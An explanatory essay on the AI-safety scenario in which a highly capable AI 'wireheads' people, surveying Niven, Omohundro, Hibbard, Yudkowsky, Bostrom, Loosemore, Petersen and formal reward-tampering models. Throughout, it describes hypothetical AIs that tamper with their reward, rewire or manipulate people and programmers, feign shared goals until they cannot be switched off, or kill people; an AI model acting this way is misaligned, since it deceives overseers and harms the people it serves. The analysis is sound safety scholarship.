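# Wireheading of humans by a highly capable AI

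## What it means for an AI to wirehead people

To wirehead people is to make them feel pleasure, approval or satisfaction by acting directly on their brains or desires, rather than through the things that normally cause those feelings. The word comes from science fiction. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might do serious harm, use it for one way a powerful AI could go wrong while doing roughly what its makers asked.

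In the wireheading scenario, engineers build a very capable AI to make people happy and score it on how happy people say they are. The AI could raise that score by curing diseases and ending poverty, which is slow and works better for some people than for others. It could also alter people's brains so that they feel happy and say so whatever their lives are like. If altering brains scores higher, a system that pursues only the score will do that. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, gives a crude example in which an AI told to "make humans happy" pumps everyone full of heroin.

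### Where the word comes from

Stories about manufactured contentment are older than the word "wireheading". SF Encyclopedia's *Drugs* entry lists soma, which brings universal euphoria in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), and Cheery-Gum, from a 1956 satire by Frederik Pohl. Cheery-Gum is the harder case because nobody can object to it on health grounds. It is harmless and non-addictive, yet it still looks set to destroy American society.

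The electrical version comes from Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, which opens in 2123 with a withered dead man grinning in an armchair. A cord runs from a wall socket to a "droud", a small black cylinder in the top of his head that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre. Reference works usually credit this novella with the word "wirehead", although its opening scene uses "current addict" instead. Niven's other stories in the same setting add the tasp, which stimulates the pleasure centre from a distance, without surgery. In that setting, using it on someone without consent counts as a violation. The tasp is closer to the AI scenario than the droud is, because the person it is used on has no say.

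Niven had real experiments in mind. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a 2014 paper by the computer scientist Yampolskiy, traces the term to James Olds and Peter Milner's work in the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains.

The idea had reached AI theory by 2008, when Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will share certain tendencies, such as protecting their goals from change. He borrowed the term utility from economics, where it means a number that represents how desirable an outcome is to an agent. An agent that pursues utility has to measure it, and measurements can be corrupted. Counterfeit utility is a high reading without the outcome it should represent, as with forged banknotes, bought exam grades and fake product reviews. On this view, human pleasure is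 also a reading. It signals that something good has happened, and drugs can fake it because brain chemicals carry the signal. Omohundro recalls a discussion about designing humanity's future in which the participants' biggest fears included people becoming wireheads.

Later summaries credit Omohundro with more than this. The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* page, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for AI researchers, says Omohundro concluded that a wrongly designed AI would prefer to wirehead humanity. In his section on counterfeit utility, he instead predicts that AIs will work hard to avoid becoming wireheads themselves. People have a pleasure signal that drugs can fake, and it is natural to infer that an AI would fake it for them, but that inference requires a separate argument.

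### Three things with one name

Much of the AI literature uses "wireheading" to mean self-wireheading, in which an AI seizes or alters its own reward signal. Omohundro's example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that count as high as possible, the robot can increase the number directly instead of playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. A robot that aims to win actual games has no reason to edit the register, because it can foresee that doing so won't win any.

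Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment, is less sure that the remedy works. In *Superintelligence and wireheading* he imagines an AI built from modules, where one module rates plans and another picks the highest-rated one. If the picking module becomes very good at predicting ratings, it may start choosing actions that rewire the rating module to give high scores. The whole system then wireheads itself, even though its stated goal was about the world.

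An AI can wirehead itself without affecting people. Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat built in the 1970s, once changed its own rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night. A more capable system might harm people to stop them from switching it off or resetting its reward counter. Yampolskiy lists subduing or killing everyone among the ways a machine might protect its reward channel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) adds that when a person hands out the reward, the AI has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Still, people matter to such a machine only because they could threaten its reward or be used to obtain it, and it would do just as well without them if its power supply were secure.

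An AI that wireheads people has reason to keep them alive, fed and neurologically intact enough to register pleasure, because its score depends on the state of their minds and would be zero if they all died. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) draws a precise analogy between a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain and an AI that inflates its own observed reward. When an AI wireheads people, they are in the rat's position and the AI is in the experimenter's.

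Omohundro's remedy doesn't help here because "make people happy" is already a goal about the world, which includes human brains. An AI with this goal could refuse every chance to wirehead itself by editing its own counter, and still wirehead the whole human population because doing so would achieve its goal.

The two failures coincide when the AI's reward consists of human approval. The judge's brain is then part of the reward channel, so changing the judge fakes both the AI's score and the judge's satisfaction. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong says that an agent wireheads when it manipulates a narrow channel intended to measure the goal, instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel stops measuring properly as a result. For example, an AI whose task is to raise air pressure wireheads if it rewrites its counter, seizes the barometers, or threatens the humans who decide what signal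 it receives. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be awful, but Armstrong would not call it a central case of wireheading, because the AI would have changed the atmosphere itself.

Apply that to people and the answer depends on what the makers were after. If they wanted people to have good lives and took felt happiness as the gauge, then drugging everyone into bliss is a clear case. If they wanted felt happiness and nothing else, the AI has simply succeeded. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, may see no failure at all. (Everyone else will want to know what the gauge was supposed to be measuring.)

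A person might also choose the wire freely, like Niven's addict. Yampolskiy counts caffeine and nicotine as mild forms of this, along with heroin. He thinks people object to it mainly on economic grounds, because wireheads take the reward and contribute nothing, and he expects the objection to weaken if machines can supply nearly unlimited wealth. Voluntary wireheading raises different moral questions from the imposed kind, but an AI could blur the line. If it spends a year persuading someone to accept the wire, that person's consent means less than it appears to, even if the AI never uses force.

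### What the AI might do to a person

The most straightforward method is to act on the brain's reward circuits with electrodes or drugs. This is wireheading in the strict sense by any definition. Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes four things called wireheading and reserves the word for direct tampering with the reward signal. His example for a brain is dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the chemical messenger dopamine.

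A second method is to rewrite people's desires so that the world as it is satisfies them, without touching their pleasure circuits. Somebody who longs for children, or for an end to a war, stops longing. Yampolskiy describes machines that make humanity perfectly happy with the universe as it is and collect their reward without doing any difficult work. He also points out that a safeguard is hard to build in, because although people strongly prefer changing the world to fit their values over changing their values to fit the world, a machine could modify that preference too. Gao classifies this method separately, as a change to the reward function, and his human example is meditation, so the category includes practices that many people admire. When an AI changes the desire directly, it fits the definition at the start of this section and counts as a strict case.

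Simulated experience is wireheading only in an extended sense. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that lets a person swap everyday reality for a preferable simulation. The person's brain works normally in the machine, producing pleasure in response to what seem to be friendships and achievements, but the problem is that these events are false. Gao classes virtual reality as tampering with the inputs to the reward function. Yampolskiy calls sensory illusion "indirect wireheading", a category broad enough to include books, films and television.

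Of all the methods, persuasion and fostering dependence fit the term "wireheading" least well. An AI might flatter people, keep them company until they need it, or gradually lower their expectations until they rate their lives highly. These methods affect the brain only in the way that all conversation does. Parents, teachers and advertisers also change what people want, and nobody calls good teaching wireheading. The worrying case is when the AI chooses a change because it raises the score, and the person's life is no better for it. These methods also need the least technology, so evidence about them can come from chatbots, while evidence about the surgical methods has to come from neuroscience.

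### Some terms

A *value specification* is the statement, code or training signal meant to set an AI's goals. A parent who tells the babysitter to "keep the children quiet" has specified a value badly, because the babysitter could comply by handing out sweets all evening. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that designing rewards is particularly difficult for things that nobody can observe directly, which surely include happiness. The essayist Tomasik notes that stating AIs' goals precisely would remain extremely hard even if they never wireheaded themselves with fake rewards.

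When designers cannot measure what they want, they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as smiles, ratings or reported happiness. Exam marks, for example, track learning fairly well until someone's pay depends on them. Yampolskiy recounts that teachers have then joined in the cheating. Amodei and colleagues call this problem Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks the goal in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it under strong optimisation. A proxy therefore becomes less reliable as the AI optimising it becomes more capable. A weak AI scored on smiles might tell jokes, but one that understands facial nerves could stimulate them directly to produce smiles.

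*Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Chess programs on ordinary phones already beat every human player, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in brain science, persuasion and engineering. Armstrong complains that people use the term vaguely, without asking which part of the system has become so clever. That distinction matters here because wireheading people would take specific abilities. An AI that understood the brain at a superhuman level but was mediocre at everything else might manage it, and wireheading people through persuasion might require even less ability.

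Finally, *wanting and liking* are separable processes in the brain. Wanting is the drive to obtain something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. People who keep scrolling on their phones after it has stopped being enjoyable are wanting without much liking. The Alignment Forum entry says that most currently imagined forms of wireheading may only motivate a person to continue, without making them happy, though it sees no reason why a truly pleasurable form could not exist. An AI scored on how eagerly people come back for more would get the same score whether they felt bliss or only compulsion.

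### Four claims

The scenario deserves serious worry only if four things are true: a highly capable AI would choose to wirehead people, it could do so, the result would last, and the result would be terrible. As an illustration, if each had a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 6 percent. Strong evidence that an AI could wirehead people also raises the odds that the result would last, because an AI able to rewire a whole population could probably stop anyone from undoing the work.

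Researchers can use thought experiments, formal models and tests of existing systems to study whether an AI would choose to wirehead people. A thought experiment can show that a goal, taken literally, permits wireheading, but not that a trained system would have such a goal. Formal models specify the conditions under which an AI gets more reward from changing a person than from serving them. Tests can show whether systems that learn from human approval tend toward changing people instead of serving them, although those systems are weaker than the one in the scenario.

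Evidence about whether an AI could wirehead people comes first from the effects that electrodes and drugs have had on animals and patients. For conversational methods, it comes from what AI systems can already get people to believe and want.

There is no direct evidence on whether wireheading would be permanent, because nobody has observed a wireheaded society. There are only arguments about who would still want to reverse the change and whether they would have the power to do so.

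The last claim draws on surveys and moral theory. Surveys record whether people would accept a life of artificial pleasure, but people can be wrong about what is good for them. Moral theory addresses the good directly, but moral theorists disagree on their premises, so it doesn't settle whether such a future counts as an existential catastrophe, roughly the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Hedonists in particular may accept the other three claims but reject the claim that the outcome is terrible.

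## Thought experiments about an AI told to make people happy

One of the earliest arguments that an AI might wirehead people was a reply to a safety proposal in Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard distrusted rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes in them as a lawyer would. He proposed giving machines something like love instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned ability into far more capable machines as their basic emotions, so that human happiness reinforces whatever the machine has just done and unhappiness discourages it.

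Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because that might reward behaviour that causes the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother's love, because a mother values each child and puts her effort where it is needed. He also wanted the machines to predict future happiness and to value things like health and wealth. The best-known criticism of his proposal leaves out most of these points.

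### The smiley-face dispute

The critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in the email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky gave two ways to satisfy a machine that detects happiness from faces, voices and body language: give people a euphoria drug, or replace them with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins that display the right expressions. The later debate often fails to distinguish wireheading people, as the drug does, from eliminating them.

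Hibbard answered that only a crude stimulus-response machine would do either. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, which would connect human happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. A baby at first responds to warmth, milk and smiles, and later develops a rich set of values about its mother. Hibbard also gave the example of his wife, saying that he loves to hear happiness in her voice but has never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

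Hibbard cares about his wife and can tell how she is from her voice. This is a good example, but it is hard to build on. The machine he proposed in 2001 is hard-wired to value the sound of the voice itself, so something has to turn caring about the sound into caring about the person. Human babies manage that step, but nobody understands it well enough to build it into a machine. An excellent model of the world does not guarantee it either, since many adults who have one still take drugs.

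The two men argued again in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether an AI built this way would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that such an AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Most people raise much the same objection when they first hear these scenarios.

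Yudkowsky (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, agreed that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from molecular smiley faces. This is trivial, because any two different images differ in their pixels. Deciding which images count as smiles is a different problem, because nothing in an image marks whether it counts. If the training photos show smiles as good examples and dogs, cats and boats as bad ones, a rule that includes molecular smiley faces and a rule that excludes them both fit the photos perfectly.

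In *Magical Categories*, an essay on the same dispute, Yudkowsky counts the ways to classify simple images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into two piles is 2 raised to that number. Training examples narrow this down only in combination with the learner's own way of generalising. He illustrates the point with a story whose source he could never find. Researchers train a neural network for the US Army on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It sorts another 100 photos perfectly, then does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the tank photos were taken on cloudy days and the forest photos on sunny ones.

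The problem with Hibbard's AI would appear late. While the AI is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing its programmers, so it looks well behaved, and nobody thinks to show it a molecular smiley face and frown in disapproval. Yudkowsky argues that once it can manufacture these faces, they outweigh any number of frantic frowns. A reader of *Magical Categories* concluded that if the AI foresees making trillions of smiles, the few it gets from its programmers are worth almost nothing to it, and its main reason for pleasing them is to keep them fooled.

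Yudkowsky also argued that even an AI with exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile would do best by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles and then copying the faces. The objection that an AI surely wouldn't be that stupid doesn't apply to this version, because the AI has made no mistake about what a smile is. Another reader thought molecular smiley faces were one of the stupidest examples available, and suggested an AI that puts a drug like Huxley's soma in the water supply and leaves everyone profoundly content. The complaint is fair, because the drugged people are human and really are content, so the AI has misclassified nothing.

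By 2006 Hibbard had dropped the hard-wiring. In a newer design, which he quoted in the same email thread, the machine keeps learning who is human and who is happy, and the people it currently recognises correct it by agreeing or disagreeing. The happiness it recognises then reinforces its behaviour. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, arguing that an AI rewarded by agreement could build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

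Hibbard's reply to this was his strongest. People agree very widely on what is human and what isn't, which is how they manage to understand each other, and a capable machine whose reward for sorting is agreement with people will learn to sort as they do. Nobody counts a molecular speaker as a person. That disposes of the speakers, provided the machine learns the consensus before it can manufacture one. (The people who correct it are the ones it already recognises as people, so an early error could confirm itself.)

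Hibbard had also listed conditions that a fair critic should grant him. His AI would score a dead person as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing the miserable. It would combine people's happiness by something like an average, so it would gain nothing by creating more people. It would also weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness and model what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The conditions do rule out killing, but they don't rule out wireheading. A drug that never wears off makes people happy in the long term, and the extra weight on unhappiness only means that the AI would drug the least happy people first. Hibbard could answer that the human consensus doesn't call a drugged person happy. The AI would then have to use the concept of happiness that people hold now, not the one they would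 hold after being drugged.

### The Golem Genie

Hibbard's machine learns what happiness is from examples. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) ask what would happen if somebody wrote the definition down. They imagine an unstoppable Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. The genie appears and announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone proposes to it.

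The genie is dangerous because it is powerful enough to use methods nobody expects and takes instructions literally, without the common sense people use to fill gaps in each other's requests. Muehlhauser and Helm think a superintelligence would resemble it in both respects. They set aside AIs that maximise their own reward signal and assume a goal about states of the world, as Omohundro proposed to remedy self-wireheading. How such an AI would carry out an instruction to maximise pleasure depends on what "pleasure" means.

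They report that many neuroscientists think pleasure isn't a sensation. The taste of sugar is one pattern of brain activity, and pleasure is a gloss added to it by "hedonic hotspots" in regions such as the ventral pallidum. If the goal is human pleasure in this sense, an AI with good enough drugs, surgery or nanotechnology could apply maximum gloss to every sensation. People could go about their days, and a toothache would be as pleasant as music. Or the AI could restructure their brains so that maximum gloss attaches to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground. Lying still would probably take fewer resources, since people who walk around have accidents and need more supplies.

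An engineer might instead define pleasure as anything that works as a reward signal, whether in a brain's dopamine system or in a computer. This definition gives humans no special status. A reward signal in software can be just a number, so the AI does best by filling its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its number as high as possible.

The goal might instead be to satisfy human desires, where a desire counts as satisfied only if the thing desired really happens. This rules out illusions, but Muehlhauser and Helm argue that the AI would still do better by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia for their current desires. People's preferences are incoherent, so no possible world satisfies all of them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea will always prefer a different drink to the one they have.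 People's preferences also conflict, as when two candidates both want to win the same election. People who wanted only to lie on the ground would have neither problem. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned in 2010 against an outcome in which an AI "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

Nobody in that world is wrong about anything, and everyone is doing what they want, which is to lie on the ground. The obvious fix is to count only the desires people have today, which for nearly everyone include not being rewired. That rules out this particular method, but it also ignores any new desires people later form for good reasons.

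Muehlhauser and Helm use these cases as intuition pumps to show how hard it is to write down human values, and they admit that they can't predict exactly what such a machine would do. Their claim that rewiring beats utopia depends on how many resources each would take, which they don't estimate. The claim is plausible for an AI that can already alter brains at will. For an AI that can't, or that would have to fight a war to do it, medicine and humor may work better for a long time.

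### From smiles to electrodes

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) named this kind of failure perverse instantiation: meeting a goal as stated in a way that the people who set it would reject. John Danaher summarises Bostrom's sequence of examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). A superintelligence told to make people smile could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a beaming smile. If the programmers anticipate this and forbid direct interference with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they instead ask it to make people happy, it could implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and keep people on a permanent "bliss loop".

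Forbidding interference with the muscles is a patch, and the AI finds a way around it. Changing "smile" to "happy" improves the goal itself, because happiness is closer to what the programmers wanted. The electrodes are harder to dismiss than the paralysed faces because they come after a series of corrections, when the programmers finally seem to have asked for the right thing.

According to *Superintelligence 12*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, the idea is as old as genies and King Midas, and the story *With Folded Hands* had applied it to AI by 1947. One participant pointed out that fictional genies cheat on purpose, to prove a point about rash wishes. Bostrom's AI violates people's unstated wishes only as a side effect. Another participant thought it easy to write a wish with no loophole: make 10 paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing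 the world. An AI that can understand "make 10 paperclips" should be able to understand the rest. This may well work for paperclips, but it transfers badly to happiness. An AI can't make people happier without disturbing their lives, so somebody has to specify which disturbances are allowed.

Bostrom also doubts that modest targets would help. An AI told to reach a certain level and stop can never be certain that it has reached it, so it always has some reason to do more. If the programmers let it stop at 95 percent confidence, it might still get there by a method people wouldn't choose. Danaher is unsure how to assess these arguments, because Bostrom considers so many possibilities and it's hard to say how far-fetched one must be before it can be dismissed.

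### A chatbot called Mink

The newest of these stories is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They imagine several versions of what happens when Mink, a chatbot trained to keep its users engaged and delighted, becomes superintelligent. In the simplest version, Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat with it around the clock and express constant delight. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a toy example and don't expect reality to be so neat.

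In the version with one minor complication, Mink prefers synthetic conversation partners to real ones, so it kills everybody and talks to the synthetic ones. With a slightly larger complication, strings of gibberish set off its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids set off human reward circuits more strongly than ordinary pleasures, and Mink spends eternity receiving gibberish. In the strangest version, it prefers angry partners to delighted ones. These scenarios rest on an analogy with evolution, in which natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes but produced people who use contraception and join monasteries.

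Only the cage story keeps people alive, and even they aren't quite wireheaded, since Mink needs only the expression of delight. If the rest of the argument is right, then an AI is fairly unlikely to wirehead humans. Training would have to work rather well for the AI to care about the feelings of actual human beings, even while missing everything else that matters about them, and sloppier training leads to gibberish instead.

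In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier makes the general complaint that its examples don't quite make sense and its premises aren't fully explained. The Mink example is open to this criticism, because the evolution analogy gives a reason to expect some mismatch between what an AI is trained on and what it pursues, but no reason to expect any of these particular mismatches.

### When the AI keeps people and when it replaces them

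Some of these stories end with blissful humans and others with no humans, depending largely on how the goal is worded. If the AI aims to maximise pleasure wherever it occurs, human bodies are an inefficient way to produce it. Suppose a wireheaded person needs 100 watts and a minimal artificial mind with just as much pleasure needs one. The power that sustains one person would then sustain a hundred artificial minds, so an AI that maximises total pleasure would replace the person with them. It would do the same whenever an artificial mind needed less power than a person for the same pleasure. Humans are safe from replacement only if evolution happened to make them the most efficient producers of pleasure possible, or if artificial minds can't feel pleasure.

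Muehlhauser and Helm's genie makes the switch when someone hands it hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. It tiles the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each in an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience there is. (Whether such a universe would be worth having is a separate question.)

If the goal specifies human beings, artificial minds no longer count towards it. Much then depends on how the goal combines different people's experiences. An AI that maximises total human pleasure has reason to wirehead everyone and produce as many more people as it can feed. One that maximises average pleasure could kill anyone who responds poorly to wireheading, which is close to what Hibbard feared. One that minimises human suffering can meet its goal with nobody alive, and Muehlhauser and Helm expect it to kill everyone painlessly.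 The familiar scenario, in which the people alive today survive in bliss, requires a goal about those people in particular.

The AI also has to work out what a human being is. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, shows that even a paperclip is hard to define. It is unclear whether one counts if it is 20 nanometres long, is so flimsy that it snaps at once, or exists only in a simulation. A human is harder still to define. Someone who lies on the ground all day in perfect bliss has no use for legs, and then no use for most of the brain. The AI saves resources with each part it removes, and at some point the wireheaded human becomes one of the tiny minds. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman who went on breathing after severe brain damage. An AI couldn't learn whether switching off her life support was murder from pictures of living and dead people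 from ancient Greece, because nobody then was in her condition.

Hibbard would reply that people agree almost unanimously on who is human. That is true of the humans they have met, but he also expected people to move their minds into machines one day, and he wanted the AI to keep recognising them as they changed. The AI would need a flexible definition of "human" to do this, because a fixed one would exclude those people. But a flexible definition could let the AI decide that humans have become something small, easy to make and permanently happy.

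### Loosemore's objection

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) contains the fullest version of the complaint that these AIs are both brilliant and stupid. The title refers to a remark by Gary Marcus in the *New Yorker* about a computer that maximises human pleasure by putting everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore also criticises a MIRI text in which a superintelligence rewires people to be happiest when sitting quietly in jars. He argues that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this as the best route to universal happiness, so he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it has the same idea.

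Programmers could add checking code, which compares the AI's goals with what the programmers say they intended. If the AI thought of the drip, it would ask them about it, be told "no" and drop the plan. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) had already called this an extremely good idea, in passages that Loosemore quotes, but identified a flaw. If the AI's preference is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code, it might do that best by rewiring their brains.

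Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. He is right if the rule is "ask first, and do nothing if they refuse", because surgery is itself an action that needs permission. Yudkowsky is right about a different kind of check, in which the AI tries to increase the programmers' satisfaction. Even the stricter rule leaves open what the AI may do while it is asking. It doesn't need nanotechnology if it can persuade the programmers to agree, and a rule against that has to specify how much persuasion is too much.

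More fundamentally, Loosemore objects that the scenarios assume what he calls the doctrine of logical infallibility. The imagined AI reasons from explicit statements, including an explicit goal, and never doubts its conclusions. He argues that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are fuzzy, its information changes and it has to cut its searches short. It should therefore take its programmers seriously when they tell it that the dopamine drip must come from a design error. He writes that the scenarios make sense only if the AI replies "I don't care" to its programmers.

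Bostrom argues, in effect, that the AI wouldn't care what its programmers meant. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he writes, in a passage Danaher quotes in the IEET summary. But its goal is to make people happy, and the programmers' intentions matter to it only as a means to that goal. Knowing what they meant would help it pretend to share their aims until they could no longer switch it off. This involves no error of logic, because the AI can doubt every belief it has, including its beliefs about how best to make people happy, without finding any reason to want something else.

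Rob Bensinger put this reply into the title of an essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, he adds that an AI could be smart enough to design its own successors but too dumb to understand human values, even if it may make no sense to imagine a superintelligence that dumb. By the time a later system understands those values, it may be too late to fix the goal. Another commenter objected that this holds only if the designers isolate the goal from everything else the AI learns. If the AI's moral sense can change too, the commenter argued, each generation should get better at moral reasoning as it gets better at other things.

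Much depends on whether the AI's understanding can change its goal. If the goal is fixed, better understanding helps the AI reach it but gives the AI no reason to change it. Understanding can even make matters worse, because an AI that is rewarded for smiles and can tell smiles from happiness will pursue the smiles directly. If the goal is learned and open to revision, the programmers' protests are evidence about what the goal should be.

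Loosemore expected AI to be the revisable kind. He pointed out that nobody had built a human-level example of the logical machine, while about seven billion people were examples of what he called swarm relaxation intelligence, in which many weak constraints together determine an answer. His forecast has held up quite well, since today's leading systems are large neural networks and nobody writes their goals into them as explicit statements. But this kind of design is a weak guarantee of safety, because some of the people who have this kind of intelligence are tyrants.

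### Petersen's objection

Petersen argues that an AI that learns its goal may also learn ethics. Nobody can write out a complex goal in code, as Bostrom agrees, so a superintelligence with a complex goal must have learned it. But it needs something to test the goal against. If it uses a deeper aim, that aim was its real goal all along, and if it has no deeper aim, any change is arbitrary. Petersen's solution is for the AI to seek coherence, adjusting its beliefs and candidate goals until they support one another and treating none of them as beyond question. People do something similar when they work out what they really want. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we think his goals have improved as well as changed.

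Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen illustrates how it can fail with Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street adapted from Derek Parfit. Hortense doesn't care at all about pain on a *future* Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to carry her there. Petersen thinks any superintelligence would also hold certain beliefs that, combined with coherent reasoning, are enough for ethical behaviour, and he concludes that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. He doesn't rest this on coherence alone, since a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible seems conceivable.

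This argument does little to rule out wireheading. Petersen assumes complex goals, and "keep these hedonic hotspots as active as possible" is a comparatively simple one. Human desires are also incoherent to begin with, so an AI seeking a coherent picture of what humans want could change the humans instead of revising the picture.

Petersen suggests in passing that several reward signals at once would be harder to cheat than one. For example, a photograph of paperclips might look right to a camera but would not weigh the right amount on a set of scales. This helps when the signals can fail separately, but Hibbard's faces, voices and body language all depend on how the person feels, so a single electrode could change them together. His measures of health and wealth would do better, since putting someone in a state of bliss does not make them richer.

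### What language models change

Most of this debate took place before any machine could hold a decent conversation. A current chatbot can explain why nobody wants Bostrom's electrode plan. Hibbard predicted that a capable machine would learn the human consensus about ordinary concepts, and that prediction has held up better than Yudkowsky's about smiley faces. The counting argument in *Magical Categories* is still correct, because infinitely many rules fit any training set. But it never showed that a learner would generalise in alien ways, and networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing and photographs generalise in fairly human ways on familiar cases. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay had suggested that forming reliable deep abstractions might be the key to intelligence. Unfamiliar cases are still a problem. For example, no training set contains beings halfway between a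 wireheaded person and a tiny artificial mind, and people have no settled view of them either.

An AI can understand why wireheading is bad without caring whether it happens. A chatbot's ability to explain the problem is therefore only weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do if its training had rewarded something slightly different.

In these thought experiments, the AI gets a one-line goal and comes to understand people later, whereas language models learn human concepts first and developers then train them towards behaviour described in those concepts. "What this person would actually want" is therefore available as a target from the start of that training, which it wasn't when Hibbard was writing in 2001. Whether training teaches models to pursue that target or high ratings from people is an empirical question, and some models do game their scores.

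The thought experiments support only a conditional claim. If a superhuman AI ends up maximising a feeling in living human beings, and it can alter their brains more easily than it can improve their lives, wireheading is the expected result. In that case, a better understanding of human wishes won't prevent it, and the AI could use the chatbot's explanation to identify the objections it would have to get round.

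## Formal models of when changing a person beats serving them

Unlike the thought experiments, formal models assign numbers to both altering people and improving their lives, so they can show how much easier altering people has to be before an AI would prefer it. The result depends on how far ahead the AI plans, how often an attempt fails, and whose opinion counts once a person's opinions have changed.

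### The person as part of the environment

Most of these models are Markov decision processes. A *state* is the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the AI can do in that state. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. The *reward function*, R(s, a, s′), gives the points the AI earns when action a turns state s into state s′. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the AI adds up these points. A *policy* specifies an action for every state the AI might meet, and the best policy has the highest expected total.

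Textbook reinforcement learning treats the reward function as separate from the environment, so the agent's actions can't change it. This is reasonable for a chess program, since the rules of chess stay the same however it plays, but it fits poorly when people supply the reward, because they are part of the environment and the AI can act on them.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it shows what a perfect reward maximiser would do. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter discussed in 2005 the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might manipulate or threaten them to get more. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter still listed this as a question, alongside whether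 AIXI would be lazy or kill itself. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter are more definite in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They argue that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it, gives the AI an incentive to gain power so that it can interfere with how people provide the reward. They also describe a variant of AIXI that learns not to seek such power and gradually relies less on a human mentor.

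A drawing in Hibbard's book shows an AI that earns reward for helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward arrives whether or not the AI helps. In the same passage, Hibbard accepts that his 2001 proposal, which Yudkowsky criticized, could lead an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that stopping an AI from wireheading itself doesn't prevent this. The fix it describes resembles Omohundro's for the chess robot. Before acting, the AI uses its reward device to score the predicted outcome of every plan. The device hasn't been tampered with at that point, so it gives a low score to any plan to tamper with it.

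An AI that wants to satisfy human preferences, and has correctly located those preferences in human beings, may still have a reason to change people. If a drug made people care only about taking the drug, the AI could hand it out to make its job easier. Demski and Garrabrant call this the human manipulation problem and draw a general lesson: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked."

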